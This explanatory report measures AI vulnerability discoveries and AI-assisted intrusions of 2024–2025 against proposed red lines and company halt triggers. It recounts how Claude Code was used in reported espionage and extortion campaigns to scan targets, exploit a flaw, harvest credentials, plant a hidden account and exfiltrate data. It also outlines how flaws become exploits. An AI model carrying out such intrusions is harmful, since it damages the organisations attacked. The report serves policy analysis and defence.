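# AI-found zero-days and AI-run intrusions of 2024–2025, measured against proposed cyber triggers for halting AI development

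## What zero-days, AI-run intrusions and halt triggers are

Much of computer security consists of finding mistakes in software, which attackers use to break in and defenders try to repair first. In 2024 and 2025 people used AI systems for both attack and defence. Some of the systems found mistakes that the makers of widely used programs had missed. Others did much of the work of breaking into networks, for a criminal in one case and for a state-sponsored group in another. Over the same period, scientists and AI companies published conditions, several of them about cyber attacks, under which the development of more capable AI should stop. Judging whether the events met those conditions requires a few terms from computer security and one from AI policy.

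### How a flaw becomes an attack

An attack that starts from a new flaw has six steps. Someone finds the flaw, shows that an input can trigger it, writes a working exploit, uses the exploit to enter a system, moves from there to other machines on the network, and finally steals or damages something.

The CVE Program's *Terminology* page, the glossary of an international catalogue of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A misspelt menu is therefore a bug but not a vulnerability. In October 2024, an AI system called Big Sleep found a vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that lets a stranger overwrite part of the program's memory. Big Sleep is run by Google Project Zero, a security research team, and Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. Project Zero explained that one SQLite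 field normally holds a column's position, which is never negative, but the program also stores −1 there as a special marker. One function treated −1 as an ordinary position and so wrote data into memory just below the space reserved for it.

At this stage a flaw is a claim about code, which may be wrong because another part of the program could block the bad value before it arrives. An input that makes the program fail proves the claim. For SQLite, a one-line database query crashed the program. The crash came from a safety check that was active in the test copy. Ordinary copies lack that check, and in Google's tests the stray write then corrupted a stored memory address that the program uses a moment later. Google Project Zero judged this "likely" to be exploitable, the strongest conclusion that a crash and an analysis can support.

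An exploit's author must control what the target does after it fails, not just crash it, and must do so on somebody else's machine. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an example of an AI writing an exploit and then using it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had caught a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and identified it as Chinese and state-sponsored. In the example, Claude scanned a target's systems and found a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. It wrote an exploit for the flaw and confirmed that the exploit worked by getting the target to send a signal back. After a human operator approved, Claude used the exploit to get in.

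The first machine an intruder reaches seldom holds what they want, so they collect credentials (passwords, certificates and anything else that proves identity to a computer) and try them on neighbouring systems. This is called lateral movement. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude pulled certificates from configuration files and tested the credentials it had gathered against databases and other internal services. The last step was to steal data. In one database, Claude copied out the account details, created a hidden user account for later visits and downloaded the results. A human then approved which data to take away.

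The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence from the attacker's side. Its "cyberattack chain" begins a little earlier, with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about a target before interacting with it. The report also notes that most tests of AI systems' cyber skills examine one skill in isolation, so a high score on finding flaws doesn't show whether the same system could carry out a whole attack.

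Finding a flaw, even a serious one, is therefore only the first step toward an attack. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper on which AI abilities would call for burdensome precautions, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that having a flaw and its exploit "is far from all that is needed" for a damaging attack. For example, the SQLite developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard of it, before it had reached an official release, so no users were exposed.

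An attacker doesn't always need a new flaw. Much real damage begins with weaknesses that the owner could have fixed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who had Claude Code scan thousands of VPN endpoints, the devices through which staff connect to an office network from outside, and pick out the vulnerable ones. The criminal used stolen credentials for much of the rest of the operation.

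Exploits are still an important part of attacks. Karnofsky's example of serious harm is NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. He worries mainly that AI could make valuable exploits so abundant that defenders might be unable to issue patches fast enough, which would leave the later steps of an attack as the only obstacle.

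### The vocabulary of flaws and targets

A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch (repair) exists. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term to an attack that exploits such a flaw, but in common use it covers the flaw as well. The second SQLite flaw associated with Big Sleep is a clear example. Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced it in *A summer of security* and said that only "threat actors" (attackers) had known of it and that they had been close to using it. A flaw stops being a zero-day when a patch comes out, but copies that haven't been updated remain vulnerable.

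That second flaw also has a *CVE number*, CVE-2025-6965. The CVE Program gives each flaw it catalogues a unique identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, so that people discussing the flaw can be sure they mean the same one. The program's public record, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), gives the cause (a query could contain more terms of a certain kind than there were columns available, which could corrupt memory), the version of SQLite that fixes it, and the finder, a Google analyst "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The record also shows how long a flaw can linger. Siemens, whose products the flaw affects, last updated its part of the record in October 2026, more than a year after the fix.

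Most records also carry a *severity score* from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US government's guide to the system, current versions label scores from 4.0 as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical. CVE-2025-6965 scores 7.2, which is rated High. An attacker could reach it over a network, which raises the score, but would need some access rights and a fairly complex attack, which lower it. Walker's phrase "a critical security flaw" is therefore looser than the official label.

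According to the same guide, the score "is not a measure of risk". It rates how bad a flaw is in itself, without considering how many people run the software or whether anyone is attacking it. When a vendor withholds details, the database's staff assume the worst and may assign a 10. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also uses the labels "High" and "Critical", but for two levels of ability in its AI models that are unrelated to the scoring of flaws.

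*Fuzzing* is the standard automated way to look for software flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Good fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and build further variants from them. Fuzzing has helped fix many flaws in software, including SQLite, but it misses some. Google Project Zero ran a well-known fuzzer on SQLite for 150 CPU-hours (one processor working for 150 hours, or more processors for less time) without finding the flaw of October 2024. Reaching new code was a poor guide to that flaw, and the fuzzer was unlikely to find it quickly unless the starting examples already included something very close to the query that triggered it.

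People also hunt for flaws, many of them for money. In a *bug bounty*, an organisation announces which of its systems outsiders may examine and what it will pay, and researchers collect a reward for each problem it confirms (HackerOne, *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?*). A shop might offer a few hundred dollars for a way to read another customer's orders. HackerOne runs such programmes for many organisations and ranks the researchers who take part. The company XBOW announced in *The Road to Top 1* that its AI system had reached the top of the US ranking. CyberScoop's trade-press report *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* dates the announcement to 24 June 2025. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reports that the system also led the global ranking by August. XBOW calls its product an autonomous penetration tester. A penetration test is a simulated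 attack that a system's owner authorises to find its weaknesses.

XBOW's system, Big Sleep and Claude Code are all *AI agents*, meaning language models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. When Big Sleep was working on SQLite, for example, its first test failed because that copy of the program lacked an add-on the test needed. The agent read the error message, searched the source code for a built-in feature it could use instead, then wrote and ran a new test using that feature. A chatbot without tools could have suggested the first test, but somebody else would have had to run it and report the result.

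The last security term is the *hardened target*, a system protected by current good security practice. An example is the network of a company that installs patches within days, requires a second proof of identity at every login, and divides the network so that one stolen password gives little access. The vulnerable VPN devices found in GTG-2002's scans are the opposite. Breaking into a hundred neglected systems may show that an AI agent is persistent and fast, but not that it could break into a single hardened one, so the kind of target matters as much as the number of victims. Well-tested software is also different from a hardened target. SQLite has had years of testing, but it is a component, and the systems that contain it may be run well or badly.

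### Halt triggers and red lines

A halt trigger has the form "if a model can do X, then stop until Y". X is an ability that would be dangerous without precautions, and Y is the set of precautions. For example, if a model could break into hardened systems without human help, its developer might have to stop training until it had secured the model against theft and could reliably block misuse.

Halt triggers derive from a somewhat milder kind of commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed that a developer or regulator name an ability in advance, the "tripwire", and promise to have certain protections in place by the time a model has it, with delay as a fallback "if needed". Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if a determined user would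 reliably fail to extract the advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer unable to manage this should not even keep the model. He adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that once the ability appears, development or deployment must halt until the protections exist. This version differs from Karnofsky's when a developer is well prepared. Under Karnofsky's, work can continue without a pause if the protections are ready when a model crosses the tripwire, so the absence of a halt does not by itself prove that anybody broke a commitment.

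Policies also differ in whether they require a company to stop training a model or only to hold back its release. In the version of OpenAI's safety policy that Karnofsky described in 2024, a model at the High level could not be released to users until protections had lowered its rating, but development could continue. Only the Critical level ruled out further development. For a halt trigger, only a stop to training or development counts.

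A trigger of this kind depends on what a model *can* do, which is hard to establish. Developers rely on tests, most of which are much easier than the feared act. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may or may not be near it, and a model that fails today might succeed with better instructions or tools. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin and acting when tests show that the ability is close. Events outside the laboratory also provide evidence. An agent's intrusion into a real company's network can't be dismissed as an artificial test, but what it shows about the model depends on how much of the work a person did and how well the company had defended itself.

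A *red line* is a limit that no AI system should cross, and it may specify no consequence for crossing it. "No AI system should break into computers on its own" is a red line. If a system did so, critics could point to the breach, but the rule doesn't require anyone to stop anything or specify who decides that the line has been crossed and when work may resume. A red line can also serve as the condition in a halt trigger, with a commitment that sets out what happens once the condition is met. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a repost of a *TIME* article, describes a proposal by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for commitments that take effect "if and when red-line capabilities are found".

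### The episodes of 2024–2025

The dates are those of the reports; for the first episode, the month is when Google told SQLite's developers.

| Date | System | Report |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Big Sleep | Google Project Zero reported a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite |
| June 2025 | XBOW | XBOW announced first place in HackerOne's US ranking |
| July 2025 | Big Sleep | Walker announced the discovery of CVE-2025-6965, an SQLite flaw that only attackers had known |
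| August 2025 | XBOW | Waisman announced first place in HackerOne's global ranking |
| August 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic reported data theft and extortion by GTG-2002, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic reported espionage by GTG-1002 against roughly 30 targets, with a handful of successful intrusions |

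## What the proposed cyber conditions say

In March 2024, AI scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI systems. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell had started the year before. One red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The other four cover systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, gather undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or mislead their makers about crossing the other lines.

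Two months later, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government. Most of the original sixteen had not yet written risk thresholds. Each company undertook to decide at what point a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose that point, and publish the result before the next summit, in France. "In the extreme", it would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Bengio welcoming these as commitments by companies "to halt their models". The commitments are voluntary and contain no threshold for cyber attacks or any other risk, so what they require in the cyber domain depends on each company's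 own policy.

OpenAI published cyber thresholds in December 2023 and revised them in April 2025. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The first of two ways OpenAI names is "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", which means running a whole attack on a decently protected organisation. The second is "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", where "operationally relevant" presumably means useful in a real attack.

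The Critical threshold also has two branches, and a model reaches it by meeting either one. The first is that, with tools and "without human intervention", the model can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it "only a high level desired goal". Only a Critical model triggers the instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security.

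Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had its own policy in 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) starts from catastrophes the company wants to prevent, including three cyber catastrophes: an automated break-in at a well-protected company, the automated use of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them, and fraud on a mass scale. Google DeepMind released its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) in February and replaced it in September with version 3.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied from May until the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it the following February.

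Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, lists "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" among the "dangerous capabilities" whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. According to the summary, the ban itself covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that "can easily be modified" to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary's definition of banned systems doesn't mention cyberattacks.

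The table divides each text into the same five parts. It leaves out Meta's fraud scenario because that scenario involves deceiving people rather than breaking into computers.

| Text | What a system must find or do | Targets | Human help | Harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | Be able to carry out cyber attacks | Any | None ("autonomously") | "Serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Governments should prevent development and deployment; no halt procedure |
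| Seoul commitments (UK Government), May 2024 | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides | "Severe risks" above the company's threshold | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot bring the risk down |
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | Remove bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks, or the discovery and use of flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole attacks; unspecified for flaws | Little or none in the automated work | None need occur | Security during development; safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
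| OpenAI, Critical, first branch | Build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels | Many hardened critical systems | None | None need occur | Halt further development until standards exist |
| OpenAI, Critical, second branch | Devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish | Hardened | A person sets the goal | None need occur | Halt further development until standards exist |
| Meta, break-in scenario, February 2025 | Complete a whole attack, such as ransom or theft of a company's key secrets, cheaply or quickly | A fully patched company network with best-practice security | None | None need occur, but the scenario must be a possible route to catastrophe | Critical: stop development. High: do not release |
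| Meta, zero-day scenario, February 2025 | Find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Popular software with best-practice protections | None | As above | As above |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy level, February 2025 | Drastically cut the cost of whole attacks | Organisations with "limited security posture" | Full automation is one example | None stated | Safeguards; a hold on release or development is possible |
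| Google DeepMind, uplift level, February 2025 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Any | Any amount | Attacks must be "high impact" | As above |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm | Any | Any amount | Expected harm "at severe scale" | Protection against theft; safeguards before external release |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Any | Any amount | Attacks must be "destructive" | Testing and expert advice; no formal threshold |
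| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Conduct unauthorised cyber attacks | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | An agency supervises removal of the ability |

### Abilities and events

A condition can depend on what a system can do or on what has happened. The IDAIS cyber line depends on what a system can do, because it contains the words "able to". If a laboratory test proved that a model could empty a bank's accounts without help, the model would be over the line even if no bank had lost anything. A costly attack in which a criminal used a model to write a few scripts would not by itself show that the model could have caused the loss alone.

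The same statement also contains a red line that a system crosses by acting. On power-seeking, the scientists wrote that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The cyber line instead uses the words "able to", which would be unnecessary if it concerned only attacks that had taken place. The item on deception complicates this reading because it mentions a system's "likelihood or capability to cross" the lines before it, as if crossing were always an act. Still, the literal reading, that a system crosses the cyber line once it is able to carry out such an attack, seems the better one.

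The company thresholds also concern abilities, even at Meta, which calls its approach "outcomes-led". Meta identifies an outcome, such as the ransom of a well-defended company, and describes a scenario that could lead to it. It then tests whether its model could make the scenario work, so a model can meet the threshold even if the outcome has never occurred.

A real attack is still evidence about a model's abilities, and in one respect it is better evidence than a test, because it can reveal an ability that testing missed. OpenAI regards the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to get the model to use an ability. The absence of a known attack proves much less, since a model may have an ability that nobody has used yet or whose use no victim has noticed.

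"Able to" also leaves open how often a system must succeed. An agent that breaks into one in ten of the companies it targets is able to break into companies, but not reliably. IDAIS gives no success rate. Meta comes closer, referring to "reliable exploitation" in its zero-day scenario. Meta also treats an ability to complete difficult hacking exercises "reliably and successfully" at a professional's level as a sign that the break-in scenario may be near. But it concedes that no fixed set of numbers would show when a model performs well enough, and leaves the decision to expert deliberation. The lack of a required success rate matters for the GTG-1002 campaign, in which a handful of roughly 30 attempted intrusions succeeded.

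### New flaws, hardened targets, human help and harm

Most of the conditions do not require a zero-day. A system that broke in using only stolen passwords would cross the IDAIS line if it did enough damage. Only OpenAI's Critical threshold and Meta's zero-day scenario require novelty. OpenAI says novel operations concern it because they are "unpredictable and scarce", and its examples are new zero-days and new methods of command-and-control, the channel through which an intruder directs the machines they have taken over. By that reasoning, a campaign that used only known tools and flaws would not meet the second branch of Critical, however many victims it had.

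The first branch requires working exploits for flaws of every severity in many hardened systems. Finding one flaw in SQLite falls far short of that, and causing a crash does not amount to a working exploit. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a Critical model as one that could produce such exploits "across all software projects". No model could ever be shown to meet that standard if it is taken literally. The 2025 wording replaced "all" with "many" and limited the test to hardened, critical systems, which makes the threshold easier to reach and to check.

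Finding flaws without exploiting them meets neither of OpenAI's thresholds. The 2025 definition of High requires "discovery and exploitation". OpenAI explained why in 2023, when it left discovery out of its lowest risk level, saying that the harm lies less in identifying individual flaws than in building an exploit and using it on a target. Arguably, though, discovery is often the scarce part, and an exploit may follow quickly once somebody knows where the flaw is. Meta's scenario allows for this by requiring flaws that expert teams would need at least a month, on average, to find. The model must find and exploit them for much less than such services cost on the black market, and "before defenders can find and patch" them. A defender who uses a model to find and repair a flaw first prevents the outcome in that instance, but still shows that the model has part of the ability.

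The conditions disagree most about targets. Google DeepMind's autonomy level of February 2025 concerns poorly protected organisations, while OpenAI's and Meta's conditions concern well-protected targets. Google DeepMind reasoned that people with limited expertise can already attack poorly protected organisations, and that automation would make the attacks much cheaper and allow them at scale. A model that broke into a thousand neglected networks at almost no cost might therefore reach Google DeepMind's level. The same break-ins would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, and would not count as complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets under its High threshold.

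Whether a target counts as hardened is mostly a matter of judgement. OpenAI doesn't define the term or explain how "reasonably hardened" differs from "hardened", so two honest investigators could look at the same network and disagree. Meta gives the example of a corporate network that is "fully patched" and requires more than one proof of identity at login. An investigator could check a victim's records against that example and give a fairly definite answer.

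Human help is also hard to classify under these conditions. "Autonomously", in the IDAIS line, could mean that nobody is involved after the attack starts, or only that the system does all the skilled work while a person watches and approves. OpenAI's second branch of Critical is clearer, since the person may contribute only a goal. Its 2023 framework also had an intermediate case, under High, in which a person supplies "a detailed strategy" and the model carries it out unaided. None of these definitions settles how to treat an authorisation gate, where an operator reads a summary and types "yes" without adding any expertise. That approval is a human intervention in the plain sense of the words, but a criminal could remove it from the next attack by changing one instruction.

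Google DeepMind's uplift levels avoid this problem because they don't require autonomy. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model would reach the February level if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten, even if experienced attackers directed every step. In September Google DeepMind dropped both the separate autonomy level and the tenfold figure. A model reaches the remaining level if it gives enough uplift to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This is closer to what people fear from AI-assisted attacks, but it is harder to measure because somebody must estimate how many attacks would happen and how bad they would be.

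The IDAIS scientists have moved towards uplift, meaning the help AI gives to human attackers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) warns that people with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year. The danger would be the same even if these people had to instruct the AI throughout an attack.

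IDAIS doesn't specify how large "serious financial losses" must be or whose losses count. A ransom of half a million dollars could ruin a small clinic but barely affect a large bank. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, which would surely count as a serious loss under IDAIS but is less than a tenth of OpenAI's financial threshold.

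OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to choose which abilities to track, and a model can be High or Critical before it has harmed anyone. So an attack that cost less than hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't show that the model used was below the Critical threshold. To cross the IDAIS line, a system must be able to carry out attacks that cause the harm the line describes. Small losses in a real attack are some evidence that the system can't do worse, but the evidence is weak if the attacker wanted secrets rather than money, or if somebody stopped the attack early.

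Popular summaries of the Beijing statement have dropped its requirements of autonomy and serious loss. A news item from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes the scientists as seeking to prohibit systems that "enable" people to conduct cyber attacks. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, uses almost the same words. Under this looser version, a model that gave a criminal real help with a minor break-in would cross the line, so a claim that AI has crossed the Beijing red line may depend on which wording the speaker has read.

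### Safeguards, no release, or a halt

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer may have to add safeguards, keep the model from the public, or stop developing it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the companies' policies and listed the conditions for halting deployment separately from the thresholds and safeguards. This separation is useful because a company can set a strict threshold with a mild consequence, or the reverse.

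The Beijing statement has a strict aim but hardly any procedure. The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and to admit AI products only from countries whose rules pass an international audit against a common standard. These measures would prevent the development of systems that breach the red lines, and developers would have to show that their systems will not cross them. If governments adopted all this, it would be stricter than a halt trigger, because a developer would need evidence of safety before building a dangerous system instead of only having to stop afterwards. But the statement gives no instructions for dealing with a system that is found to have crossed a red line already.

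At their next meeting, in Venice later in 2024, the scientists supplied part of the missing procedure. They proposed "early-warning thresholds" set below the red lines, according to Gardels, who reproduces their recommendations in full. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the chance of harm is low. States "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training, which would pause training until they did. This is the closest the scientists came in 2024 to proposing a halt trigger, and it is only a suggestion to governments.

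Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced AI development until the new regulator was running and had rules and a review process in place. No cyber condition triggers the pause, and an attack by an AI system would not prolong it.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped the sentence in its policy about possibly halting development. The February version said that if available safeguards might not be enough, the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". When a model reaches the cyber level, the September version requires a case that its deployment safeguards are adequate, but "only for external deployment, not further development". Google DeepMind would still have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft to a standard that it judges adequate. The February version was still in force at the time of Big Sleep's second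 SQLite finding, in July 2025.

OpenAI's rule to halt development at Critical is firmer. Read literally, though, it lapses once the company has specified suitable standards, even if it has not yet met them. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so specifying the standards would not be enough for the company to continue. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework that was public in 2025 before any of its models reached Critical, and therefore before the halt could apply.

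The decision would also rest with OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Another clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is a concession to competition, because a developer that holds back alone may do little to reduce the danger once others have released the same ability.

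Meta's policy labels its Critical risk threshold "Stop development" and its High threshold "Do not release". The stop applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the policy's scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta defines "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each had a model that could break into a well-protected network, neither model would uniquely enable the break-in, because the other could be used instead. On a literal reading, the rule would therefore bind Meta only while it was ahead of everyone else. Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces this test with whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which removes the difficulty.

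If a model passed the 2025 test, Meta would first pause development to investigate whether other obstacles stood between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the policy and test again, and the model could drop to High, where development continues but the model isn't released. If it found none, development would stay stopped until Meta had adequate mitigations. The process has some logic, since a break-in at one company isn't a catastrophe in itself, but it means that Meta may first respond to a model meeting the condition by amending it.

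Anthropic had the most concrete rule on pausing training, but a cyber ability could not trigger it. If a model needed a higher level of security than the company could yet provide, Anthropic would "pause training" of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Only formal thresholds could create that need, and Anthropic set them only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. It put "Cyber Operations" on a separate list of abilities that called for investigation. The entry covered discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". For these abilities, Anthropic said it would consult experts, run tests before or after release, and consider giving some users less access than others.

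Anthropic's reason was that it didn't yet know where a cyber threshold should lie or what safeguards it should require. It added that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. The first point is fair, as the vagueness of the other companies' definitions suggests. But the lack of a threshold had a practical consequence. Each company's policy governs only its own models, so the two intrusion campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025, both of which ran on Claude, fell under a developer policy with no cyber threshold.

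## Finding unknown flaws in widely used software

The first branch of OpenAI's Critical threshold and Meta's zero-day scenario both require a model to find new flaws and exploit them. In 2024 and 2025, AI systems found new flaws in a database engine, an encryption library, the Linux kernel and other widely used software. How much these discoveries count towards either condition depends mostly on how much of the search people had already done and what an attacker could have done with each flaw.

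### Searches that started from a clue

Big Sleep grew out of a Google Project Zero framework called Naptime. It gives a language model a code browser for reading source files and a debugger, which runs a program on a chosen input and shows where it stops. Until autumn 2024, the team measured its progress on small programs with known flaws.

In its first large trial on real software, the team looked for flaws similar to ones already repaired, a method borrowed from attackers. Developers who repair a flaw sometimes leave a similar one elsewhere, and attackers have continued to find and exploit them. Google Project Zero calls this search variant analysis, and thought it suited language models better than an open-ended search. A model told to find any flaw in a large program has no obvious place to start, but if it has just read a repair, it can start from the specific theory that a similar mistake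 is probably still there.

Google's researchers chose SQLite as Big Sleep's target. DARPA (2024), the US defence research agency, had announced in August that systems competing in its contest had found one real bug in SQLite. It was a null-pointer error, which usually does no more than crash a program, and the researchers wondered whether Big Sleep could find something worse. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and manually removed the trivial ones and those that only touched documentation. They then gave the agent the developers' description of a change along with the altered lines, and asked it to look through the current code for related problems that might remain.

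The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It started from a large change to how SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables, whose contents SQLite computes on request instead of storing. The agent suspected that some condition would go wrong, but did not make clear which one. It tried queries in the debugger, settled on generate_series, a built-in virtual table that lists numbers, and crashed the program in a function it had not set out to examine. After the crash, its explanations got much better. It identified the special marker −1 as the cause and wrote a one-line query to target that case. The error was a stack buffer underflow, a write just before the start of the reserved memory.

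The flaw had little to do with the change the agent started from, though Google Project Zero says human researchers often find bugs in the same roundabout way. The team published highlights of one successful run but not how many runs failed, so the success rate is unknown. The agent also seemed to know more about SQLite than the researchers did, presumably because SQLite's code is public and much discussed. It would be less familiar with the private software of a bank or a power company.

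Years of fuzzing had missed the flaw in SQLite, apparently because little of it tested the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, tested a copy of SQLite that lacked the generate_series function. Another test program contained a version of the function from before the mistake was introduced. A set-up for fuzzing a program with the flawed version existed, but hardly anyone seems to have used it. When the researchers fuzzed that program themselves for 150 CPU-hours, they found nothing, even though the starting examples contained both of the necessary keywords. But their fuzzer, AFL, is poorly suited to a query language, because SQLite rejects most of the altered queries for syntax errors. The team thought a fuzzer written specifically for the target would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep.

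Calling the flaw a "zero-day" is accurate but generous, because it was fixed before any official release and an attacker would not have found it on an ordinary user's machine.

The SQLite flaw of July 2025, CVE-2025-6965, was in released versions, and attackers already knew about it. Google's threat analysts had found signs that someone was preparing to use a zero-day, but they couldn't identify the flaw. According to a spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the analysts passed their "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it.

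Google declined to describe the indicators or the attackers, so outsiders can't judge how much searching Big Sleep had left to do. Joyce (2025), the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, gave a hint in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writing that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to find the flaw. If the agent knew which two versions to compare, it could already rule out most of SQLite. The work still mattered because the attackers might have struck at any time, but Big Sleep was rediscovering a flaw that they had already found by means Google did not disclose. The attackers were presumably ahead of Google in exploiting it too.

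The flaw also would not have given a stranger direct access to a system. SQLite's maintainers, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability*, wrote that an attacker must be able to inject SQL statements, which means getting an application to run database commands of the attacker's choosing. In April 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its assessment to the CVE Program's record. It rated the possible technical impact as total, but it listed a proof of concept rather than active attacks and judged that attackers could not automate the flaw's use.

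In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 more flaws in open-source software, during what iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* describes as a large-scale run. The agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*, and a human expert then reviewed the findings to keep false reports from reaching developers. This comes closer to discovery without human intervention than either SQLite episode. But reproducing a flaw only means triggering it again, and Google withheld the details while developers worked on fixes, so readers at the time couldn't tell how serious the flaws were.

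### Telling real flaws from false ones

A language model can produce any number of plausible bug reports, so someone has to check which ones are real. A crash makes much of this checking easy, and another Google project in 2024 relied on crashes throughout. To test a code library, a fuzzer needs a fuzz target, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to a particular function. People used to write these targets by hand, which left a lot of code in popular projects untested.

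Google (2024) had a language model write the fuzz targets instead. The model drafted a target and fixed it until it compiled. After a short run to catch obvious faults, the target ran for longer, and the model worked out what caused any crash. People still had to repair the flaws. By November 2024 the method had extended fuzzing in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160 in January, and had reached more than 370,000 lines of code that earlier targets had not. In one project the tested code grew from 77 lines to 5,434.

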